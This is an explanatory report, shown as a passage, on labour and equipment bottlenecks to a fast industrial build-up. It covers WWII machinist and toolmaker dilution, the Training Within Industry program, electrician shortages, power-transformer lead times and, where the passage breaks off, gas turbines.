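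Dilution thus relieved the shortage of machinists by increasing the demand for toolmakers and machine tools, both already scarce. It also concentrated that demand in the months before production began, when hundreds of plants were converting at once. McSherry said that Ford alone needed 6 million hours of work from toolmakers and jig makers to convert its plants, the equivalent of 3,000 people working for a year. That is more than half the number of toolmakers the employment offices had found looking for work in 43 states in 1940. At the same time, an aircraft company was trying to recruit 450 toolmakers in Detroit for a West Coast plant that built B-17 bombers. The company could not make the jigs without them, and this was holding up production of the bombers.

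Better pay could move a toolmaker to another firm more easily than to another city. Over the eleven years covered by the 1951 survey, 43% of the toolmakers changed employer but less than 9% changed city. Aircraft plants in Los Angeles attracted few toolmakers from elsewhere during the war and had to train their own. Only about a third of the toolmakers in the aircraft industry in 1951 had served an apprenticeship, compared with more than four-fifths in the car industry. A converted car plant already had its toolroom staff. This lends some support to the *AI 2027* idea of starting with existing car factories, although Ford had such a staff and still needed the 6 million hours.

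Many plants responded by diluting toolmaking as well, dividing the job among partly trained people supervised by qualified toolmakers. Almost half of the surveyed toolmakers who entered the trade during the war had not served an apprenticeship. The share among all wartime entrants was probably higher, because the survey covered only people still working as toolmakers in 1951. Many wartime entrants never learned the whole trade and could not keep a toolmaking job once the shortage eased.

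### Training Within Industry

The new operators also needed teachers, and a good machinist was not always a good teacher. The National Defense Advisory Commission set up the Training Within Industry program (TWI) in August 1940 to help war plants train people on the job. Channing Dooley directed it, and companies lent it most of its staff. Its first assignment was to address a shortage of 350 workers who could grind precision lenses. According to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a consultant's account, TWI found that the work consisted of twenty operations and that a craftsman normally had to master all of them. Joiner and Welner mention that newcomers could quickly learn some of these operations, such as centering and inspecting the lenses.

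According to the program's final report, as summarized in AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, training time fell from sixty months to less than four. Joiner and Welner put the normal training at three years rather than five. In either case, the longer training taught the whole trade and the shorter training only part of it, so the four-month trainees could not have replaced experienced lens grinders in every task.

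TWI concentrated on teaching supervisors how to teach. Its job-instruction method had four steps, which the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Training Within Industry (TWI)* lists as preparing the worker, presenting the job, trying it out and following up. The supervisor first put the newcomer at ease and asked what they already knew about the job. The supervisor then showed and explained one step at a time, stressing the points that determined whether a part was good or spoiled. The newcomer did the job while the supervisor corrected mistakes, and then did it again while explaining the key points aloud. The newcomer then worked alone, and the supervisor came back to check. TWI adapted the method from one that Charles Allen, a vocational instructor, had developed for shipyards in the First World War.

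Dooley told the editors in 1942 about a foreman who had been ordered to improve output in a lagging shop. The foreman complained that he had told the man there five times what to do. When the superintendent asked whether he had shown the man how, the foreman answered, "Hell, no, he ought to know how."

The course consisted of five two-hour sessions for groups of up to ten. TWI expanded it by training trainers. By February 1942 its 61 specialists had taught over 1,200 instructors, who had taught nearly 25,000 foremen and lead workers in just under 1,000 plants. By the end of the war 1.75 million people had taken at least one TWI course.

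The program also encouraged upgrading, which means moving workers up in small steps. Dooley advised a plant that needed a milling-machine operator to promote someone from the shaper, a simpler machine, move a drill-press operator to the shaper, and put the new recruit on the drill press. All three had to learn a new job, but none had much to learn. Over time a few would become nearly all-round mechanics, and Dooley recommended giving the best of them a full four-year apprenticeship.

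TWI collected many success stories. One manufacturer of surgical lamps the size of a grain of wheat had thought it took a year to train a woman for the work. It reported that beginners were making good lamps after three months. A company in Baltimore said that within two weeks one of its grinding operations had no spoiled work and no accidents. These stories have no comparison group, and firms with poor results had less reason to write in.

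Bianchi and Giorcelli provide a much better test. TWI wanted to train every firm that applied but had too few instructors. Each instructor worked in a single small district and usually taught only one of three courses: job instruction, job relations (how to manage and motivate workers) or job methods (how to improve a process). As a result, only 6,056 of the 11,575 applicants received training, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the firms themselves. Bianchi and Giorcelli compared the trained and untrained firms from five years before the training to ten years after it, allowing for county, industry and date of application. Before the program, the two groups were similar in size and sales, and their performance was following the same trend.

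Sales at firms that took a single course rose 5.3% within a year relative to the untrained firms. The gap reached 21.7% in the eighth year and was 16% in the tenth. Total factor productivity was 6% higher within a year and 27% higher after ten years. The program's direct cost was only about $88 per trained supervisor in 2020 dollars, excluding the time people spent in class. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in a comment under the same title, reproduced the results and found that they held with different samples and estimation methods.

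The effects are large for ten hours of teaching, but most of the gain came too late to help with mobilization. Only 8% of the trained firms had received their first course by the end of 1942, so the study provides little evidence about the tooling-up period. The job relations course also had larger effects than the job instruction course. Firms that took the job relations course had fewer strikes and were more likely to pay performance bonuses, so the gains probably came more from better management than from faster training of machine operators.

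### Did mobilization make factories more productive?

Wartime factories clearly became better at making the same product over time, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pressure of orders. More orders may make a plant more efficient, but efficient plants may also attract more orders. In *Discussion*, a comment on an early version of Ethan Ilzetzki's research, Chodorow-Reich (2021) writes that causality here runs "in all directions".

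In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) uses changes in military strategy to measure how demand affected productivity. When the services needed more of one kind of aircraft and less of another, orders shifted between plants for reasons unrelated to how well each was run. Using archival records for individual production lines, Ilzetzki found that higher demand raised productivity, mainly in plants already close to capacity. These plants improved their production methods, bought more parts from outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. Plants with slack mostly used their existing capacity more fully.

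In preliminary results, Ilzetzki (2021) estimated that productivity rose 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand. If this relationship held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 15%, and a plant would still need about 74% more labor, equipment and materials to double its output. Learning eased the shortages, but most of the extra output still required extra inputs.

The economic historian Alexander Field reaches a much less favorable conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), he argues that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1945. Firms had to switch from goods they knew well to unfamiliar ones. Shortages of materials such as rubber sometimes idled plants, and managers hoarded supplies and workers in case they could not get more later. In Field's view,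 learning made up for only part of this loss.

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because they measure different things. Ilzetzki tracks an aircraft production line's physical output relative to its inputs over time. Field compares the value of all manufacturing output with all inputs, and so includes the losses from changing products. Suppose a factory gets $100 worth of cars from a given set of inputs. After conversion it gets $50 worth of aircraft from the same inputs, and three years later $80 worth. Productivity on the aircraft line has risen by 60%, but the factory is still 20% less productive than before the war. Field's result depends partly on how statisticians value a bomber against a car, a problem Ilzetzki mostly avoids by comparing each production line only with itself.

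The starting date also matters, because the gains that Ristuccia and Tooze found in metalworking cover 1929 to 1944 and include the recovery from the Depression, while Field starts in 1941, when factories were already much busier. Robert Gordon, another economic historian, suggests in a passage quoted in Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth* that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the rapid productivity growth between 1920 and 1970. That could be true even if factories were less productive during the war itself.

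The losses Field describes are especially relevant to a conversion meant to take only a year, because they come at the start and learning takes time to make up for them. Better planning could reduce the idleness and hoarding, and AI might shorten the learning. But workers would still be making an unfamiliar product, and in the first months they would probably produce less with the same machines than before the conversion.

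## Electricians and the building trades today

Machinists and toolmakers were scarce in 1940 because most of the work was cutting metal. A build-up today would begin with new factories, power plants and data centers (buildings full of the computers that run AI), none of which can operate until electricians have wired them. American contractors report more trouble hiring electricians than any other trade.

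### The work and the training

At a substation, which connects a site to the grid and lowers the voltage, specialist crews usually install the high-voltage equipment, and electricians run the control wiring and lighting. Inside a data center, power passes through transformers, switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers) and backup batteries before it reaches the computers. Electricians set this equipment in place, bend and hang metal conduit, pull cables through it, fasten the cables to terminals and test the circuits. In a factory, they also connect motors and control cabinets. Testing is as important as wiring because a loose connection can start a fire months later.

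Most electricians learn through an apprenticeship of four or five years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, apprentices typically get 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training each year, and technical instruction in subjects like electrical theory, blueprint reading and the electrical code. Federal apprenticeship standards recommend at least 144 hours of instruction a year, so a five-year apprentice spends about 10,000 hours on site and 720 in class. People with military or construction experience can sometimes qualify sooner. Most states then require electricians to pass a test and get a license. The requirements differ by state, so an electrician who moves may need a new license.

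Each registered program also has to limit the number of apprentices per qualified worker, and some states set their own limits. If the limit is one to one, a contractor with 50 qualified electricians can take on at most 50 apprentices. A government could waive the limit, and AI instructions might make each apprentice more useful, but someone competent would still have to check their work because electrical mistakes can kill people.

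Many construction apprentices never finish their training. *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* (Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, 2024) followed 335,212 people who entered apprenticeships between 2013 and 2023. By the end of the study, 40% had dropped out, 25% had finished and 35% were still training. About 20% left in their first year. Electricians were less likely to drop out than apprentices in most other trades, and union programs kept a larger share of their apprentices than nonunion ones.

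*Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024) examined a program with roughly 40,000 apprentices, 32% of whom do not finish. The most common reason apprentices gave for leaving was low pay. Only 49% of those who left had had a supportive mentor on the job, compared with 76% of current apprentices, though the survey reached just 149 people who had left. Employers can raise apprentice pay quickly, but good mentors are harder to add because they are the experienced electricians every site wants.

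### Official figures and industry estimates

Americans held about 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 896,900 in 2035, an increase of 9%. It also projects about 72,700 openings a year, roughly nine in ten of them to replace people who retire or leave the trade. The job counts include apprentices as well as fully trained workers, according to the bureau's *Five apprenticeship occupations had hourly mean wages above the U.S. all-occupations average* (2024). There were 115,471 active electrician apprentices in 2022, according to the trade magazine EC&M, and the number has probably grown since.

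Industry groups give much larger figures for the shortage. Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a lobby for construction firms, estimated in January 2026 that the industry needed 349,000 "net new" workers that year and 456,000 in 2027. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) says ABC's model adds about 3,450 jobs for each extra $1 billion of construction spending. The total covers every building trade, and more than half of the 2026 figure would replace retiring workers.

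Independent Electrical Contractors says in *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* that 80,000 net new electricians are needed each year. Over ten years that would nearly double the number of electricians, whereas the official projection is an increase of 75,900 over the whole decade. The group may have mistaken yearly openings, most of which are replacements, for additional jobs. It represents nonunion firms and wants the government to drop rules that it thinks favor union apprenticeships, so a large shortage helps its case.

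Unions have reason to stress scarcity because it helps them recruit and bargain. IBEW Local 3, a branch of the main electricians' union, wrote a few years ago that 10,000 electricians leave the trade each year and only 7,000 enter. The figure for entrants is hard to reconcile with more than 115,000 apprentices, even if a third of them drop out. The branch also said the trade was expected to grow 6% a year, but the official projection was 6% over ten years.

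AI companies want more electricians and would benefit if electricians' wages fell. Meta is spending $115 million on an academy, run with ABC, that trains people and places them at data-center sites. That amount is about 0.2% of what Meta plans to spend on a single data center in Louisiana.

### Testing for a shortage

An employer who says there is a shortage may only mean that good workers cost too much. In *Shortages of machinists* (1982), Neal Rosenthal of the Bureau of Labor Statistics defined a shortage as too few people available and willing to work at the existing wage. In a real shortage of a skill that takes years to learn, employers should hire trained workers away from one another, pushing up their wages relative to other occupations. Employers should also use more overtime, accept less skilled people and train more newcomers. Vacancies should be high and unemployment low.

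National pay figures do not show a severe shortage of electricians, at least up to the spring of 2025. Electricians' median annual pay rose only 1.3% in the year to May 2025, from $62,350 to $63,190, while the median for all workers rose 3%, from $49,500 to $50,980. The median for the construction trades as a whole was $58,150. More apprentices in the count could have held down the electricians' median, and the figures predate the hiring of 2026.

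More recent evidence points to a tighter market. Construction firms had 298,000 vacancies at the end of September 2026, according to official American data cited by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *掀起技工争夺战！得州数据中心以数倍薪酬“虹吸”电工等建筑工人* (2026). The vacancy rate was 3.4%, up from 2.4% a year before. Another trade association, the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), surveys its industry every year. In its *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81% of firms with openings for electricians had difficulty filling them, the highest share for any trade. Across all trades, 55% of firms had raised hourly workers' base pay by more than they did the year before.

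Training has expanded as well. According to Independent Electrical Contractors, the number of nonunion construction apprentices has grown by more than 60% since 2020, and the number of union apprentices by about 20%. The other two signs, overtime and lower hiring standards, are harder to interpret. Electricians often work overtime, but overtime is always common on construction sites. Licensing limits how far employers can lower their standards. Half of the firms in the AGC survey said that the available candidates lacked the skills, certificates or licenses for the job, down from 57% in 2025, so by this measure hiring had become slightly easier.

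The same survey found considerable slack in parts of the industry. Over the previous year, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5%, while 34% had expanded by as much. Among firms with over $500 million in revenue, 79% had expanded. This evidence suggests that electricians were scarce in 2026, but mainly in certain places and on the largest projects.

### Local shortages and traveling crews

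In November 2026 CNBC reported from Abilene, Texas, a site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-center program backed by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Scotty Wristen, a master electrician there, said that data centers paid at least three times what he could offer and that one local company had lost 42 workers in one day. Both figures come only from him. Thousands of workers have moved to Abilene since 2025, according to a summary of the CNBC report in 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026).

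A small city could not have staffed such a project itself. If electricians were spread evenly across the country, a city of about 130,000 people, roughly the size of Abilene, would have around 300. A project that needed 2,000 would require more than six times the city's supply, but only a quarter of 1% of the nation's electricians. High pay and travel allowances can therefore fill one site within weeks or months, but this leaves fewer workers for other builders. Abilene's homebuilders now compete with the data centers for workers, and houses there take longer to build and cost more.

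The effect on prices also varies by region. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, found that building costs had risen more than 7% in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with a national average of 3.9%. Travel pay relieves local shortages only if other regions have workers to spare.

It is harder to find a specific data center that opened late for lack of electricians. According to Voltgrid News, CNBC did not link a delay of any stated length to a project. PwC, which advises large technology companies, says in *The real risk to the AI economy* that some of them are already pushing back data centers. In the AGC survey, 42% of firms reported that a lack of workers, their own or their subcontractors', had delayed projects, and 29% blamed shortages or long lead times for electrical equipment. Firms could give both reasons, and the survey did not measure how long the delays lasted.

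The best-known delay to a named project is at TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona. In July 2023 the Taiwanese company postponed production there from 2024 to 2025. It said that too few local workers knew how to install its specialized equipment, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions disputed this explanation. If TSMC was right, the missing skill was more specialized than a trade, and even a large supply of licensed electricians would not have provided it.

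### Prefabrication

Builders can also reduce the number of workers they need on site by having parts of the electrical system assembled in a factory. Workers there mount switchgear, batteries and control panels on a steel frame, wire them together and test them. Electricians on site then connect the finished module to the incoming supply and the outgoing cables.

Suppose an electrical room takes 10,000 hours to build on site, and 6,000 of those hours can move to a factory. Workers there have benches, good light and the same design every time, so they need only 4,500 hours. Total labor falls by 15%, to 8,500 hours, but site labor falls by 60%. The factory can be in a region where workers are easier to find, and work there can start while crews on site are still pouring the foundations.

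Factory assembly is a form of dilution, so it too is worthwhile only when many units share a design. Workers still have to install long cable runs and make the final connections on site. The factory also needs the switchgear earlier than the site would have, so a late delivery can cancel the time saved.

### How long a larger intake takes

Redirecting workers and moving work to factories make better use of the electricians a country already has. The following estimate of how quickly training could add more assumes that qualified electricians hold 700,000 of the 821,000 jobs and apprentices hold the other 120,000 or so. If 31,000 people start a five-year apprenticeship each year and 32% drop out, as in the program that Rege and colleagues studied, about 21,000 finish each year.

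ABC estimates that about a fifth of electricians are over 55. If they all retire over the next ten years, the trade will lose 2% of its members a year. If another 1% leave each year for other reasons, total losses will be 21,000 a year, the same as the number of new entrants, so the workforce will stay level.

Now suppose that the intake rises at once and stays high, so that A more apprentices finish each year than before. The newcomers leave at 3% a year too. After n of the larger classes have finished,

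extra qualified electricians = A × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03

The first larger class finishes after five years, and another finishes each year after that. Expanding the workforce by a quarter means adding 175,000 people.

| Rise in intake | Extra finishers a year | Years until the workforce is a quarter larger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,500 | 27 |
| 100% | 21,000 | 14 |
| 200% | 42,000 | 9 |

These estimates are probably optimistic. Independent Electrical Contractors estimates that 38,000 to 43,000 people finished construction apprenticeships, across all trades, in fiscal year 2025. Based on their share of apprentices, about 15,000 of these would be electricians. If so, and if other routes into the trade make up the difference today, doubling the intake would take 19 years. The official projections also imply that about 8% of electricians leave the occupation each year, though that figure includes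 apprentices who quit and people who may return.

Shortening the course would help more than improving retention. Halving the dropout rate without raising the intake would add about 5,000 finishers a year, and the gain would level off just short of a quarter. If the intake doubled and new apprentices trained for three years instead of five, the 14 years in the table would fall to 10.

Apprentices do useful work long before they qualify, so the amount of wiring done would rise sooner than the table suggests. But in the first year or two, the extra apprentices would take up the time of the people teaching them. Once the doubled intake had filled all five classes, there would be about 240,000 apprentices, or one for every three qualified electricians. Many of those electricians work alone or in maintenance, so the teaching would fall mostly on the construction firms that are already busiest.

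Longer hours would add labor much faster. If every electrician went from 40 hours a week to 50, total hours would rise by a quarter at once. The real gain would be smaller, because many already work overtime and tired electricians have more accidents. A government could also postpone other construction, as officials in 1941 cut off machine tools for civilian goods. Oxford Economics expects data centers to make up 4.5% of American construction activity in 2030. Doubling that work would take roughly another 4.5% of construction labor from other projects, and a larger share of the electricians, because data centers need more wiring than most buildings.

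## Power transformers

A factory or data center cannot draw power from the grid without transformers, which change the voltage of alternating current. American buyers waited about a year for a large transformer in 2021. By 2025 the average wait was about two and a half years.

### What a transformer does

The power a line carries equals its voltage times its current, but the power it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. Sending 100 megawatts at 20,000 volts takes 5,000 amperes, and a line with a resistance of one ohm would lose 25% of that power as heat. At 200,000 volts, the same line needs only 500 amperes and loses 0.25%. Power companies therefore raise the voltage at the power plant and lower it again near their customers.

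A transformer changes voltage using two coils of wire, called windings, around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first winding keeps reversing the magnetic field in the core, and the changing field produces a voltage in the second winding. Each winding's voltage is proportional to its number of turns, so a transformer with 100 turns in the first winding and 1,000 in the second converts 20,000 volts into 200,000.

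Generator step-up transformers connect power plants to the grid, and substation transformers lower the voltage for a town or a large site. According to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026), a large one can weigh 400 tons and be as big as a two-story house. Distribution transformers, such as the metal cans on utility poles, are much smaller and work at 34,500 volts or less. Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly equivalent to megawatts.

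### Building a large transformer

Engineers first design the windings, insulation and cooling for the customer's site, and the customer approves the drawings. Doble Engineering's *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process* notes that factories often build only one or two transformers of each design, so skilled workers do much of the work by hand. Taishan Transformer, a manufacturer, allows one to two weeks for design, though a large unit with unusual requirements probably takes longer.

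Workers then cut and stack thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel to form the core. The mill rolls and heats this steel so that its crystals line up and it magnetizes easily in one direction, which reduces the energy wasted each time the field reverses. The United States has only one producer, AK Steel, according to *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025), so transformer makers also import steel and finished cores. Their monthly imports of cores rose from $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* (Chopra and Boucher) reports that the steel's price almost doubled after January 2020, partly because producers had expected weak demand during the pandemic and cut output.

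Meanwhile, winders wrap insulated copper conductor around a form, turn by turn. A misplaced turn or damaged insulation can make the finished machine fail. Cuthrell writes that manufacturers struggle to find people with this expertise. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, drafted in 2024 by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of executives who advise the president, attributes the lack of workers partly to the demands of training, the working conditions and the rural location of some plants. Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske write in *Mind the gap* that copper wire of the right specification is also scarce. Taishan gives a combined time of two to four weeks for the core and windings.

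After fitting the windings onto the core, workers have to dry the insulation, which is mostly cellulose. Moisture weakens it electrically and mechanically, as ABB Review (2005) explains. The whole assembly goes into an oven, where heat and a vacuum draw the water out. With the conventional hot-air method, this can take more than seven days for a 220,000-volt transformer, according to Your Electrical Guide. Many makers use a faster method in which hot vapor condenses on the assembly and heats it evenly.

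The number of drying ovens can limit a factory's output. Virginia Transformer's plant in Rincon, Georgia, has three for large units. If each unit occupies an oven for eight days, three ovens can dry at most 137 transformers a year, no matter how quickly the winders work.

A crane lowers the dried assembly into a steel tank, and workers fill the tank with hot oil under vacuum. The oil insulates the windings and carries away heat. Workers at Virginia Transformer later drain the oil, apply a high vacuum to remove surface moisture and refill the tank. The transformer then stands for a time before moving to the test bay, where engineers apply voltages well above normal and simulate lightning strikes. If it fails, workers may have to take it apart and repeat weeks of work. Taishan allows one to two weeks for assembly and tanking, and one week for filling and testing.

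Heavy units then travel by ship, barge or special railcar, with sensors that record any jolts. The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers. Mexico is the largest supplier, with 34% of the value of all transformer imports in the year to July 2026, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). Buying from Mexico avoids an ocean voyage.

### How long buyers wait

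The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie has surveyed American lead times throughout the shortage. Its analysts Chopra and Boucher report that lead times averaged around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, when large units took 80 to 210 weeks. Boucher and colleagues report an average of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, ten fewer than in the previous quarter. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives 144 weeks for step-up units in the same quarter.

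Many articles from 2026 still rely on that survey. The Climate Leadership Council's average of 2.5 years, published in November, probably comes from it too. Several newer figures are for the longest waits, so they can't be compared with an average. In January 2026, S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* reported waits of up to 40 months, based on an interview with the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker. In May, pv magazine cited PwC analysts' estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units.

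In 2026, lead times exceed 12 months for most power transformers and 24 months for the largest, according to the *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* from Rystad Energy, a research firm. Power Peak Digest, summarizing Rystad's findings, reports that some large units take three to six years, but that waits and prices have largely stopped rising over the past year. The shortage seems to have leveled off but not ended.

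Older lead times allow a rough split between time in the queue and time spent making the transformer. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that large transformers typically took 7 to 14 months before the pandemic. Queues were short then, so this was presumably mostly making time, including the wait for steel and wire. If making a transformer still takes that long, the queue accounted for about 15 to 22 months of the 2025 average of 128 weeks, or between half and three-quarters. Taishan puts work on the factory floor at 6 to 10 weeks in total, but a seller has reason to give short times, and the figure probably describes fairly ordinary units.

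Faster design would therefore do little to shorten the wait for most customers, because engineers can design a transformer while the order is in the queue. AI could help more by designing transformers that need less winding labor or less of the scarcest steel, which would let a factory finish more of them each year.

Better purchasing might also shorten the wait. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that "there is not a shortage" and that he could deliver a substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He blames utilities' lists of approved vendors, which keep out less familiar manufacturers. Tarver has an interest in saying so, because he adds 12 to 15% to the factory's price, and Power Magazine points out that utilities have legitimate requirements for testing, cybersecurity and domestic content. But his times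 are compatible with Rystad's finding for most units, and factories abroad may well have openings that American buyers overlook. An AI system could search for such openings and check unfamiliar designs quickly. The first buyers to use it would gain the most, before others began competing for the same openings.

### Demand, prices and the size of the shortage

Wood Mackenzie estimates that American demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, while demand for substation power transformers rose 116%. Electricity demand rose only about 7% from 2019 to 2024.

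Solar power accounts for much of this difference. NIAC compares a 1,000-megawatt conventional plant that runs at 90% of its capacity over a year with solar farms that average 18%. The solar farms need 5,000 megawatts of panels to produce the same energy. They also need about five times as much transformer capacity, because transformers have to handle a plant's full output on a sunny day. Utilities also have old equipment to replace. In a 2020 government study cited by NIAC, the average large transformer in service was 38 years old, close to the end of its design life.

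Between 2019 and 2025, prices rose 77% for power transformers and 45% for step-up units, according to Power Magazine. More expensive steel and copper explain part of the increase, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' profit margins on power transformers had also grown fourfold. The higher prices gave manufacturers more money for new plants, but supply did not quickly rise to match.

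Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand for power transformers and 47% short for step-up units. These percentages are hard to reconcile with lead times that have stopped rising. Suppose customers order 100 transformers a year, factories deliver 70, and the lead time is 128 weeks. The backlog is then about 172 transformers and grows by 30 a year. To keep the lead time from rising, factories would have to raise deliveries by about 17% every year. Some may have done so, but part of the estimated shortfall probably consists of purchases that buyers postponed or gave up.

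Forecasts for 2030 also differ. Wood Mackenzie expected the shortfall to narrow to 5% for power transformers and 14% for step-up units, because of new factories and weaker government support for renewable energy. Yao and Dvorkin are less optimistic in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026). They calculated how much transformer capacity and other grid equipment the United States would need, converted it into tons of material, and compared that with the likely supply. A conventional transformer needs about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per 1,000 MVA, while a data-center transformer needs less steel but 280 tons of copper.

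*JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports a model's projections for U.S. transformer supply in 2030. If electricity demand grows modestly, there is no shortage. If demand grows quickly, supply falls almost 15% short, and the gap widens to about 25% if trade disruption also cuts off up to 70% of the materials from unstable trading partners. In the same model, copper becomes a limit from 2027, followed later by steel and nickel.

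Yao and Dvorkin use materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because factories rarely publish their limits. Their model therefore leaves out the number of winders, ovens and test bays. Copper may also be a weaker constraint than it appears, since transformer makers could outbid some of its other users. Transformer makers have fewer alternatives for electrical steel.

### Why distribution transformers recovered sooner

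Distribution transformers went through the same shortage but recovered much faster. Cuthrell reports that their average lead time fell from more than 100 weeks in 2023 to about 30 weeks in the second quarter of 2025.

Part of the earlier demand was temporary. The U.S. Department of Energy attributes the shortage partly to purchases that buyers had put off during the pandemic. Wood Mackenzie found that many utilities had also stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023. A utility that normally uses 1,000 a year might order 1,500 in each of two years and build up a reserve of 1,000. It can then order 500 a year for the next two years, which frees factories to work through their backlogs. A utility can stockpile a common pole-top unit that fits thousands of sites, but rarely a large transformer designed for one substation.

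Demand for distribution transformers had also grown less, by 34% since 2019 compared with 119% for power transformers as a group. Factories for small units are relatively cheap to expand. Central Moloney's new distribution plant in Florida cost $50 million, about a ninth as much as the large-transformer factory that Hitachi Energy is building in Virginia.

The recovery was uneven. Wood Mackenzie expects a surplus of pole-top units by 2030 but a worsening shortage of three-phase pad-mount transformers, which sit in steel cabinets on the ground and supply sites such as factories, charging stations and data centers. An industrial build-up directed by AI would need many of them.

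### New plants

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to transformer capacity in North America since 2023, according to Power Magazine, and have announced more since that count. The largest projects take years to open. Details of the Mississippi plant are from Kowalski (2026), *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*.

| Maker and location | Investment | Planned start of production |
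|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $421 million | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | $528 million | 2029 |

The Gallman plant will make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA. Hitachi planned to break ground in late 2026, so building and equipping the plant will take more than two years before production starts. Existing sites can often expand more cheaply. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million in Georgia to raise output by 70%. Rystad expects factories worldwide to add nearly 200,000 MVA of annual capacity in 2026, with the United States adding the most. Using all of that new capacity would take roughly 200,000 tons of steel a year, some of it electrical steel, based on Yao and Dvorkin's figure for conventional transformers.

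A new plant also takes time to clear the old backlog. Suppose an industry receives 100 orders a year, delivers 100 transformers and has a lead time of 128 weeks, so its backlog is 246 transformers. If new plants then raise output to 130 a year while orders stay at 100, the backlog shrinks by 30 a year, and the lead time takes about four years to return to 50 weeks. Including construction, buyers would wait six or seven years for a normal market. If orders also rose to 130, the backlog would not shrink.

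Like the toolmakers of 1940, transformer makers worry that demand will collapse after they expand. Chopra and Boucher write that a new investment can take decades to break even. Many firms see little reason to take the risk when their factories are full and margins are high. NIAC thought a collapse unlikely because electrification would keep demand high. But policy can change before a new factory pays for itself, and the cut in support for renewable energy has already lowered forecasts of demand for step-up transformers.

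NIAC proposed long-term contracts and a "virtual reserve" in which the government would be the buyer of last resort, much like the wartime pool orders for machine tools.

### Standard designs, old units and reserved slots

Standard designs could raise output at existing factories. If ten utilities accepted the same 100 MVA design, a maker could order steel for all ten, reuse the drawings and give winders the same job repeatedly. It could also start building before it knew which utility would take each unit. NIAC blames the variety of designs for holding back automation, and a coil-winding robot would be easier to program if the transformers were identical. AI could help utilities find a design that suits most of their sites, though each utility would have to accept a transformer less closely matched to its own site.

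Owners can also get more out of the transformers they already have. Sensors that track temperature and load allow an operator to run a unit harder on a cool day without overheating it. Yao and Dvorkin find that this gives only partial relief. Some developers refurbish old units to use until new ones arrive. Repair shops can do this without waiting for a slot at a transformer factory, but they need old units with suitable ratings, and many of those are still in use.

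Other buyers pay to reserve a production slot, sometimes before they have chosen a site. Some utilities now order five years ahead, according to *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026). Early orders help a maker plan if the projects go ahead. But if several developers reserve slots and only one of them will build, the queue looks longer than it is, and makers have another reason to doubt that demand will last.

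Data-center companies are well placed to compete for slots. Power Peak Digest reports that recent European contracts for units of 50 to 100 MVA cost $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, or $3 million to $3.5 million for a 100 MVA transformer. This is a small part of the cost of a large data center, so its owner could pay double to open a few months sooner. Yury Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the highest premium, and small utilities to lose out. The builders of the zones in *AI 2027* could also pay a premium while they were still a small part of the market. Some data-center developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, according to pv magazine, although gas turbines also have long backlogs.

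## Gas turbines

American data centers that have their own power plants usually run them on natural gas. But a buyer who ordered a large gas turbine in mid-2026 faced a wait of roughly three to five years.

### Inside the hot section

A heavy-duty gas turbine is an engine for power plants, built around one heavy rotor. Rows of spinning blades at the front compress air, and burners mix the air with fuel and ignite it. The hot gas expands through more rows of blades at the back and turns the rotor, which drives both the compressor and a generator. Fixed vanes between the rows steer the gas onto the next blades. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, so the plant gets more electricity from the same fuel.

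Hotter gas makes a turbine more efficient, so engineers have raised gas temperatures beyond what many of the materials inside can withstand. According to ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, the engine would destroy itself without well-designed cooling. The problem is worst in the hot section, the first rows of vanes and blades behind the burners.

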